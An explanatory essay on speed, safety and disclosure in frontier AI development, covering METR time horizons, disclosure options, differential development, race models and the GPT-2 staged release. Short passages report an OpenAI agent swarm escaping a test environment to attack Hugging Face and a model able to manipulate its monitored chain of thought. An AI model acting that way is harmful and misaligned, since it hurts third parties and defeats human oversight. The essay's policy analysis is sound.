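# Speed, safety and disclosure in frontier AI development

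## What developers trade off and what they can disclose

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They also do much of the research meant to keep those models safe, often using the same computers and similar methods for both, so a company that publishes its safety work may help competitors build stronger models. Suppose a team at one of these companies has built AI agents for alignment research, which studies how to make a model pursue what people intend. The agents propose experiments, run them and report the findings. The team could publish the result (that the agents work, and how well), the code, both or neither. With the code, a university safety group could have the same agents running within days. A rival company could too, and might use them to make its next model more capable, since designing experiments and interpreting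 the results are much the same work in either field. If the team publishes nothing, nobody outside the company can check the claim or build on it. Anthropic has faced a version of this decision with its automated alignment researchers (AARs).

### Capability, alignment and safety research

Developers make a frontier model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) processes an enormous body of text and predicts the next word or word fragment at each point. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would have given the true continuation a higher score. The resulting network contains a great deal of knowledge, but so far it only continues text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts, so lower is better.

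The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and others from people's opinions of the answers.

Capability is what a model can do, regardless of what people use it for. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. A model can be very capable but poorly aligned. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were capable enough to carry out the attack but not aligned well enough to refrain from it.

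Safety research includes alignment research, as well as work on monitoring models, securing them against theft and testing them for dangerous abilities. Much of it uses the same training stages as the rest of a developer's work, which causes problems because a safety method can also make models more capable. For example, a researcher who finds a better way to score answers that are hard to check can use it to train a model to be more honest or to program better, and will probably be asked to do both.

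### Two kinds of speed

"Speed" in this debate can mean how fast AI capabilities advance or how fast safety work advances. People who want AI companies to move faster on safety may still disagree about whether those companies should build stronger models in the meantime.

A widely used measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. To find it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's success rate against human time. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended. Because the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning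 and cybersecurity, a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do whatever an office worker does in two hours.

In November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented results on AI research and development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task frontier models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Progress is slower to appear in work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came close to METR's standard and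 those of a year earlier fell well below it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

The trend looks more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

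AI agents also do worse on the work researchers actually hand over than on test tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's own November figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, requiring 80% success in both. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This discrepancy is a serious problem for forecasting when AI will do research alone, but less of a problem for the claim that capability is advancing quickly, which rests on the slope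 of the trend.

Safety work has no such chart, and there is some reason to expect automation to help it less. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of capability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that a computer can easily check answers in these fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Much alignment research can't be checked this way. For example, no test suite can confirm that a model that behaves well under observation would also behave well when it has a real chance to misbehave. Parts of the field do have clear scores, though, and agents may be as useful there as anywhere else.

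OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher, but that the company cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, but also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

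### Why one company cannot set the pace

A developer has a fair amount of control over how fast its own safety work goes, because it decides how many people and how much computing power to assign to it. It has far less control over how fast frontier capability advances, because the frontier is defined by the most capable model, whoever trained it. If a company four months ahead of its nearest rival stops training, the frontier stays where it is for about four months, and then the rival advances it. The delay could be longer if the rival had been relying on the leader's work, or shorter if the leader's staff leave for a company that is still training.

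Stopping also hurts the company that does it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. In twelve interviews, researchers expected companies to keep such models to themselves to avoid helping competitors. In ten, they expected the need for revenue and investment to force a release. "Holding a model back is expensive," a startup founder told them. The sample is small, and most of the 182 people invited did not take part, but under either expectation a company has little room to slow down alone.

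Restricting work on one model can shift computing power to others, even within one company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Then, on August 7, 2026, it imposed further security limits on work with GPT-6 Astra. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop. This was one week at one company, and the limits were meant to secure a particular model, so it is weak evidence about what a deliberate slowdown would do. It does suggest that a rule about one model mostly redirects effort unless it also limits computing power.

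### Five kinds of disclosure

Even if a company cannot set the pace of the field, it can choose what the field learns from it. It has more options than publishing or keeping quiet, because kinds of disclosure differ in what they provide and to whom.

Publishing **methods and code** reveals the most. A competent team can rebuild a technique from a good description, and can use working code without rebuilding anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, and METR has since moved its evaluations to it from in-house software. Any developer can use Inspect, including one that only wants to know whether its next model is stronger than its last. This openness also lets outsiders catch mistakes. A reanalysis like ErnestScribbler's would be hard to do if METR didn't publish the data and analysis code behind its time horizons.

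**Results** are findings shared without the methods behind them. In September 2026, Pachocki disclosed that GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its chain of thought, the written reasoning that companies monitor for signs of misbehaviour. Safety researchers learn from this that a common safeguard is getting weaker, while competitors learn almost nothing about how to train a better model. Announcing a success helps competitors more. If the team with the alignment agents had announced only that the agents worked, every rival would still have learned that the approach is worth funding and could have avoided spending a lot of time on approaches that don't work.

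**Internal figures** describe how a company works without revealing its techniques. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a day. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents. OpenAI said it wanted to inform the public, encourage other companies to disclose, and help the field agree on how to measure these things. Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its research AI does. Governments and the public can learn roughly how far automation has gone from such figures, but so can investors and rivals, who may decide to spend more on agents. The signal effect is the change in what others do because a disclosure shows how far AI has come, apart from any method it reveals. How much anyone learns from these figures is open to question,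 because an agent-workday measures running time, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in at least once.

**Model access** lets outsiders test a system. METR runs each model six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all, and people then check suspicious successes for cheating. It sets up special access controls for the models it tests that are not public. Access for paying customers reaches far more people, including rivals. A rival can use a released model in its own research or train on the model's answers, which is known as distillation. One of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to hold back their strongest models partly for this reason.

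**Reports to governments or evaluators** go to a few readers under agreed terms. An agency or outside assessor can see evidence that a company would never publish, while rivals see only the published version. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers who can't see such evidence have to decide how far to trust the assessor.

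The team with the alignment agents could combine these options. It might publish the result, give the code to an evaluator, and release nothing else until it knew more about what the agents could be used for. Whether this is better than full publication depends on how much outside safety researchers and rivals would each have done with the code.

### Two meanings of dual use

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The worry is spillover, the capability progress that safety research causes, in the same company or elsewhere. A dual-use disclosure in this sense is a publication that helps both safety work and capability work. No one involved needs to have bad intentions, since the rival that benefits is running a lawful business and may do good safety research too.

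In security and biology, "dual use" more often refers to misuse by attackers. Kahn reported that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The skill that finds a flaw for a program's owner to fix will also find it for an attacker. A publication can be dangerous in this way without affecting the pace of AI, as with a working exploit for one old piece of software. Conversely, a cheaper way to run training experiments would help a competing company a great deal but an attacker very little.

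These risks therefore call for different precautions. A company can often guard against attackers by waiting until the owners of vulnerable software have repaired it, or by giving access only to people it has vetted. Waiting helps less with spillover because there is no repair to wait for, and vetting helps little when the most likely users of a training method are well-known companies with the computing power to exploit it. Secrecy limits only the spillover that reaches other companies. The developer's own capability researchers can still read the work and use it to make the next model more capable.

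## When speeding up both safety and capability leaves people safer

Safety research can speed up capability even when a company keeps it secret, so a developer that wants to make people safer has to ask how much its work speeds up safety and how much it speeds up capability. The usual framework for this is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before the weapons they protect against.

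In a 1955 passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, began as a safety method and also improved products. Still, differential development requires only that some choices speed up safety more than capability, even if the two can't be cleanly separated. A simple model can show what "more" has to mean.

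### A test with two speed-ups

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once developers have done C units of capability work, and that they do c units a month. Keeping it safe takes S units of safety work, and they do s units of that a month. AI then becomes dangerous after C/c months and the safety work is finished after S/s months, so it is finished in time if S/s is at most C/c.

Suppose a company publishes something that raises s by a fraction a and c by a fraction b. Safety then takes S/(s(1+a)) months, and the danger arrives after C/(c(1+b)) months. The disclosure multiplies the ratio of the first time to the second by (1+b)/(1+a), which is below one exactly when a exceeds b. So in this model, a disclosure helps if it speeds up safety by a larger percentage than capability.

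Suppose reaching a dangerous capability takes C = 100 units of work, at c = 10 units a month, and the safety work takes S = 60 units, at s = 5 a month. The danger arrives in 10 months and safety is ready in 12, two months late. The company then publishes a method that speeds up safety work by a = 30% and capability work by b = 15%. Safety researchers now do 6.5 units a month and finish in about 9.2 months, while capability researchers do 11.5 and reach the danger in about 8.7. Safety is now about half a month late instead of two months. For safety to be ready in time, a would have to be at least 38%.

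The 30% and 15% gains both come from an extra 1.5 units a month. The percentage is larger for safety only because safety started out half as fast. A method can therefore pass the test while helping capability just as much in absolute terms, so the claim that a method "helps safety more" is easier to make than it sounds.

How much the remaining half-month matters depends on how the danger leads to catastrophe. If catastrophe follows as soon as the danger arrives, protection that comes half a month late is no better than protection that comes two months late. Economists more often treat the risk as a hazard, a chance of catastrophe per month. At a hazard of 1% a month, two unprotected months carry a risk of about 2% and half a month carries about 0.5%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds a second kind of hazard, which comes from each step to a stronger model and is the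 same however quickly the developer takes the step. Extra time helps against this second kind only if safety researchers use it to learn.

### Work that research cannot hurry

The test assumes that better research can shorten every month of safety work. Suppose instead that 8 of the 12 months are spent waiting and only 4 on research. The same disclosure cuts those 4 months to 3.1, so the safety work takes 11.1 months. The danger still arrives after 8.7 months, about 2.4 months before the safety work is finished. That is worse than publishing nothing, even though a is still twice b.

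Comparing the percentages is misleading because they apply to different numbers of months. The disclosure saves 0.9 months of safety work but shortens the time available by 1.3 months. If b were above 25%, the danger would arrive before the eight months of waiting were over, so no speed-up of safety research would be enough.

Capability work may involve waiting too, since developers have to build data centres and let training runs finish. If 6 of the 10 capability months are waiting, the disclosure brings the danger forward by only half a month, and publishing helps again.

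| Situation | Safety ready (months) | Danger arrives (months) | Safety late by (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Disclosure, no waiting | 9.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure, 8 months of waiting in safety | 11.1 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Disclosure, waiting in safety (8) and capability (6) | 11.1 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

The alignment researcher Nate Soares argued in *a note about differential technological development* that enough alignment work must be done in sequence to refute most claims of the form "my research helps alignment more than capability". In Soares's illustration, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. If human-level AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for those problems,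 even if that research completes the other 900 person-years. Soares put work on new concepts in the sequential category, because a field sometimes has to build on a bad framing for years before somebody finds a better one. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among people.

One reader of Soares's post objected that engineering speeds up a great deal when more people join, as it has in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would look like even in principle. Another reader thought developers might not need a comprehensive theory. They could use practical alignment methods that work for the models they have, then use those models to help align the next ones, provided the methods stay ahead of the models. The companies now seem to be attempting something closer to this than to the programme Soares had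 in mind. If it works, AI agents might do much of the thinking in far less time than the decades people would need. Soares's numbers are invented, so they show that the problem is possible but not how large it is.

Building institutions is a more certain example of work that takes calendar time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) notes that economic policies and legal rules take time to put in place. A regulator has to hire staff, consult the companies it regulates and give them time to comply, and a better alignment method doesn't shorten those steps. Some technical work also has a minimum duration, such as testing whether a model stays reliable through six months of use.

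Other safety work can't be done until models are more capable. One of Soares's readers gave the example of image networks. The internal filters of small networks that recognise handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those of larger image networks are mostly interpretable. When researchers are waiting for a model worth studying, faster capability progress shortens their wait, so the test makes the disclosure look worse than it is. But faster progress also leaves them less time to use what they learn.

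### What rivals do with the news

A disclosure can raise b by teaching rivals a method (spillover) or by showing them how far AI has come, which changes what they do (the signal effect). A well-known model of a race between AI developers suggests that the signal effect can be dangerous even without spillover.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI succeeds equals that team's safety level, and if it fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity",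 so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The risk then depends on what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these results:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, both choose total safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting safety would improve a team's chance of winning, but the extra risk it would bear if it won cancels the gain.
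- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. The risk is 33%.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The risk is 42%.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.3. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, for a 25% risk. If both learn how close they are, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. But if the rival's capability were 0.4, the same knowledge would let the leader choose total safety, and the risk would fall from 25% to zero. Knowing a rival's capability therefore raises the risk in close races and lowers it in uneven ones, and at these settings the increase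 outweighs the reduction. As Armstrong and colleagues also found, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower and capability counts for little.

Adding competitors can raise the risk more than adding information. With five teams and everything else the same, the formulas give a risk of 60% when no team knows anything and about 67% in each of the other two settings. So a developer could do more harm by publishing code that lets three more companies join the race than by publishing a figure that shows two existing rivals where they stand.

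Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, challenged the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added a "decisiveness" setting for how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 6, and a 52% chance at 1. For the values they plotted (an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44), public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, cutting corners improves the chance of winning too little to justify the risk, even in a close race, and teams that know they are far behind have less reason to take risks.

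Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the United States, which privately believed it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have slowed that race. In the satellite race, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik publicly demonstrated a close rival's real capability, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had previously given low priority. These examples are useful illustrations, but one or two for each combination of gap and secrecy are too few to test the theory.

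Frontier AI is hard to place on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new models are. But a company that comes second can still sell its model and catch up next time, so a small lead is less decisive than it would be in a race for the first atomic bomb.

Another reason to doubt that information about rivals is generally harmful is that, in both of these models, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of the current state of safety. They race if that risk is low enough, and can keep to a safe pace if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible, and each firm holds back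 only because it expects to see the other break away in time to respond. Restraint becomes harder the longer firms hide internal models before deploying them, and in the middle range it becomes impossible beyond a certain delay. Disclosing which models a company has built but not yet deployed therefore makes mutual restraint easier.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds an exception to that result when firms can stop only once, and permanently. Slow news of a rival's stopping prolongs the race. But when firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first. If the news arrives very quickly, stopping works again.

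There is little evidence from real behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a short, stylised race made unsafe choices when they fell behind, which is some evidence against the hope that laggards will give up once they learn their position. The central findings came from exploratory analyses, though, so they need to be replicated. Overall, the models suggest that news of a narrow gap is dangerous mainly when rivals can't respond to each other's restraint, so they don't support a general rule that signals are harmful.

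### The argument that documenting automation both helps and signals

Figures on how much of a company's research AI does are a difficult case for the test. They teach no method, so they help or harm only through what people do after reading them. The argument that they do both has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders cannot measure how much of a developer's research AI does, so governments, evaluators and safety researchers depend on what the developer tells them.
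2. Some of these readers will act on the figures early enough to reduce the danger.
3. A developer that publishes the figures also shows them to rivals and investors.
4. Some rivals and investors will respond by putting more into automated AI research than they otherwise would have, or by taking fewer precautions.
5. Publishing therefore helps safety and speeds up capability, and it leaves people safer only if the time gained through premise 2 is worth more than the time lost through premise 4.

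Premise 1 is fairly well supported, because METR can estimate what a released model can do, but those estimates don't show how a company divides its work between people and agents. Premise 3 is true of publication but not of a confidential report, although nobody outside the agency that receives such a report can check its figures or act on them.

Premise 2 may still hold even though governments are slow, because a published figure may lead a legislature to start sooner without making it work faster. In the example with eight months of waiting, starting everything two months earlier would put safety measures in place in time, as long as the figure didn't also speed up capability. Early warning may therefore be the main safety benefit of this kind of disclosure, and a developer that publishes late loses most of it.

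Premise 4 depends on what rivals already believe. Frontier developers use their own coding agents, test each other's products and hire each other's staff. A figure that confirms what they expected should change little. A figure lower than they feared might even calm them, as an honest count of Soviet missiles might have calmed the United States. A surprisingly high figure is dangerous, and a company seeking investment has a reason to produce one. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk by persuading competitors that cutting corners is worthwhile. A developer can reduce this problem by explaining what its figures don't measure, though investors may not read the explanation.

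### Openness, restraint and keeping the lead

The case for openness is strongest for safety methods. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that people can deceive themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capability, because feedback on capability is quicker and clearer. Outside critics should therefore improve safety work more than capability work. Outsiders are also more likely to work on safety, since everyone shares the benefit. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. In the test, a is large because many groups can use the method, and b is small because rivals gain little from it.

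This argument doesn't extend to publishing everything. Bostrom expected safety researchers to share most of their work in any case, so a general move to openness would speed up capability more than safety. He also thought that early openness might do little harm, because the information would spread anyway before the final stages of development. That reasoning is weaker now that AI agents do part of the research at frontier companies.

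Those who favour restraint can point out that a company can still publish next year if it waits, but can't undo publication. That is a good reason to wait when a developer is unsure whether a exceeds b. The people making the estimate also usually want to publish, and the effects are vague enough that they can almost always find a reason to. Von Neumann thought secrecy about technology lasts perhaps five years at best, but even one year could be useful in a race that a few months can decide. Openness also brings competitors closer together, which was Bostrom's main worry. Suppose a team needs six months to build and test controls after its AI is otherwise finished. If a rival is two months behind, the team has to skip most of that work or give up its lead.

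Withholding a method also keeps it from safety researchers elsewhere, while the company's own capability researchers can go on using it. A developer that withholds its papers but keeps training at full speed protects its commercial position, possibly without making anyone else safer.

A third position is that a cautious developer should move fast to stay ahead. Bostrom gave an early version in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that advances which help offence and defence equally are neutral unless responsible countries make them, in which case they add to a useful lead. For companies, the argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI, that a careful company would take more precautions than its rivals, and that only a company with a lead has time to take them. The race model supports this directly, because when capabilities are public and enmity is full, the leader can choose a level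 of safety up to the size of its lead. On this view, even work with b larger than a can be worthwhile if the gain stays inside the careful company.

But speeding up the leader doesn't slow its rivals. If two companies would both reach a dangerous level of capability in 10 months and one speeds up to get there in 9, it can pause for a month before the other catches up. It can use that month to make its own model safer, but the danger from the other company still arrives in month 10. The argument therefore needs an additional premise about what the leader does with its lead. It might learn things from its advanced model that protect everyone, share them with the rival, or persuade governments to set rules.

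The leader also has to be willing to slow down and lose some of its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, a leader whose rival never slows down earns slightly more by racing from the start (0.3448 per unit of initial profit) than by keeping to the safe pace until the rival catches up and then racing (0.3396). *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a larger lead reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The argument for keeping a lead therefore depends on evidence that the particular company would slow down when it mattered. As Bostrom observed, most groups will consider themselves unusually altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are, so a company's statement that it would slow down is weak evidence.

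### What the cases have to supply

To apply the test to a real disclosure, one would need to know:

- how much it speeds up safety work (a), and who is doing that work;
- how much it speeds up capability (b), with spillover and the signal effect counted separately;
- how much of the remaining work on each side research can shorten, and how much is waiting;
- how many months remain before the danger arrives;
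- when others would have discovered or learned the same thing anyway;
- how large the leading developer's lead is, and what it would do with it.

When others would have found the method can by itself determine whether publishing makes people safer. In the earlier case, with eight months of waiting in safety and none in capability, publishing made safety 2.4 months late. Suppose capability researchers would have found the method themselves after three months, while safety researchers would never have found it. If the company publishes nothing, the danger then arrives after about 9.1 months and safety is about 2.9 months late. Publishing brings the danger forward by only 0.4 months instead of 1.3, and safety is still 2.4 months late, so publishing helps after all.

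Some of these quantities are observable, including whether rivals adopt a published method, whether it improves products, and how many safety groups use the code. The signal effect is harder to observe, because a company that spends more on agents after reading a competitor's figures may have already been planning to do so. The most important number is how much danger a month of safety research removes, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured it.

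Much depends on that number in Gan's own scenario, which uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Without protection, the final model would carry about 57 times the monthly risk that the scenario allows. Removing the excess would take about 17 months of safety research, even if the developer devoted all its computing power to it. The developer has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 before a rival could catch up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no way of dividing the computing power would meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

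## From GPT-2 to publication embargoes: how companies decide what to publish

Companies have to decide what to publish without knowing most of these numbers. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it said it was worried that people would misuse the model. Developers now also withhold work for competitive reasons, and they hold back research as well as models, including some safety research.

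### The staged release of GPT-2

In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, although it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a technical paper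 and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI knew that other groups could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. In May it settled on a staged release, in which it would put out larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | What else OpenAI released |
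|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

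Four outside research groups studied the models during the delay. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

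*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation. OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not see everything, and government agencies and sophisticated criminals don't usually plan on public forums.

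The absence of visible misuse does not show whether the delay worked. GPT-2 may have been harmless all along, or people may have used the nine months to prepare. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now takes the first view. In *Our principles* (2026), he called the worry "misplaced" but said it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each one. In November, Madison Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that the worry had returned with much stronger models.

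Many researchers criticised OpenAI at the time for withholding the model. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites Zachary Lipton, who suggested that doing so was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he accepted that they were, but argued that the danger made openness more important because researchers need access to a tool to guard against its misuse. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research can progress sustainably only if developers consider how people might misuse what they release.

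Critics who called withholding GPT-2 futile were partly right. A competent group could rebuild the model within months, but the delay still kept it out of general circulation for about half a year. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of none that had released a full-size model. Some held back deliberately, including Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who had intended to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish theirs, partly to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

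### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides of this argument borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security industry's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics cited the industry's maxim that secrecy is a poor defence. Shevlane and Dafoe thought neither side should assume that the lessons of software security applied to AI, and they proposed a more general way to decide what to publish.

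They compare how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent it. For attackers, this depends on two things:

- **Whether they would get the knowledge anyway.** They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers.
- **Whether they can use it.** A paper may contain everything an attack needs, or it may be useless without money and further expertise. Attackers can also learn from defensive work, for example by studying a detector in order to evade it.

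The same two questions apply to defenders, but the benefit to them also depends on finding and spreading a solution. Publication helps them more if it leads many people to work on the problem, if an effective solution exists, and if they can spread it cheaply. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps highly skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since experts can often rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights (the final values of a model's parameters) help anyone who can't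 afford to train the model.

OpenAI published the ideas behind GPT-2 but withheld the training code and the weights of the larger models. This held back a spammer with little money much more than a large technology company. By August 2019, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. The staged release was a serious attempt to limit misuse, but it gave well-funded rivals almost as much as full publication would have. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. It wrote in February that the ideas behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

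Software flaws are a poor analogy because they are unusually easy to fix. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, its maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Attackers also had a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Disclosure therefore helps defenders much more than attackers.

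AI misuse often exploits social habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging some of them. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news for research, found that the articles their detector missed were harder to detect afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

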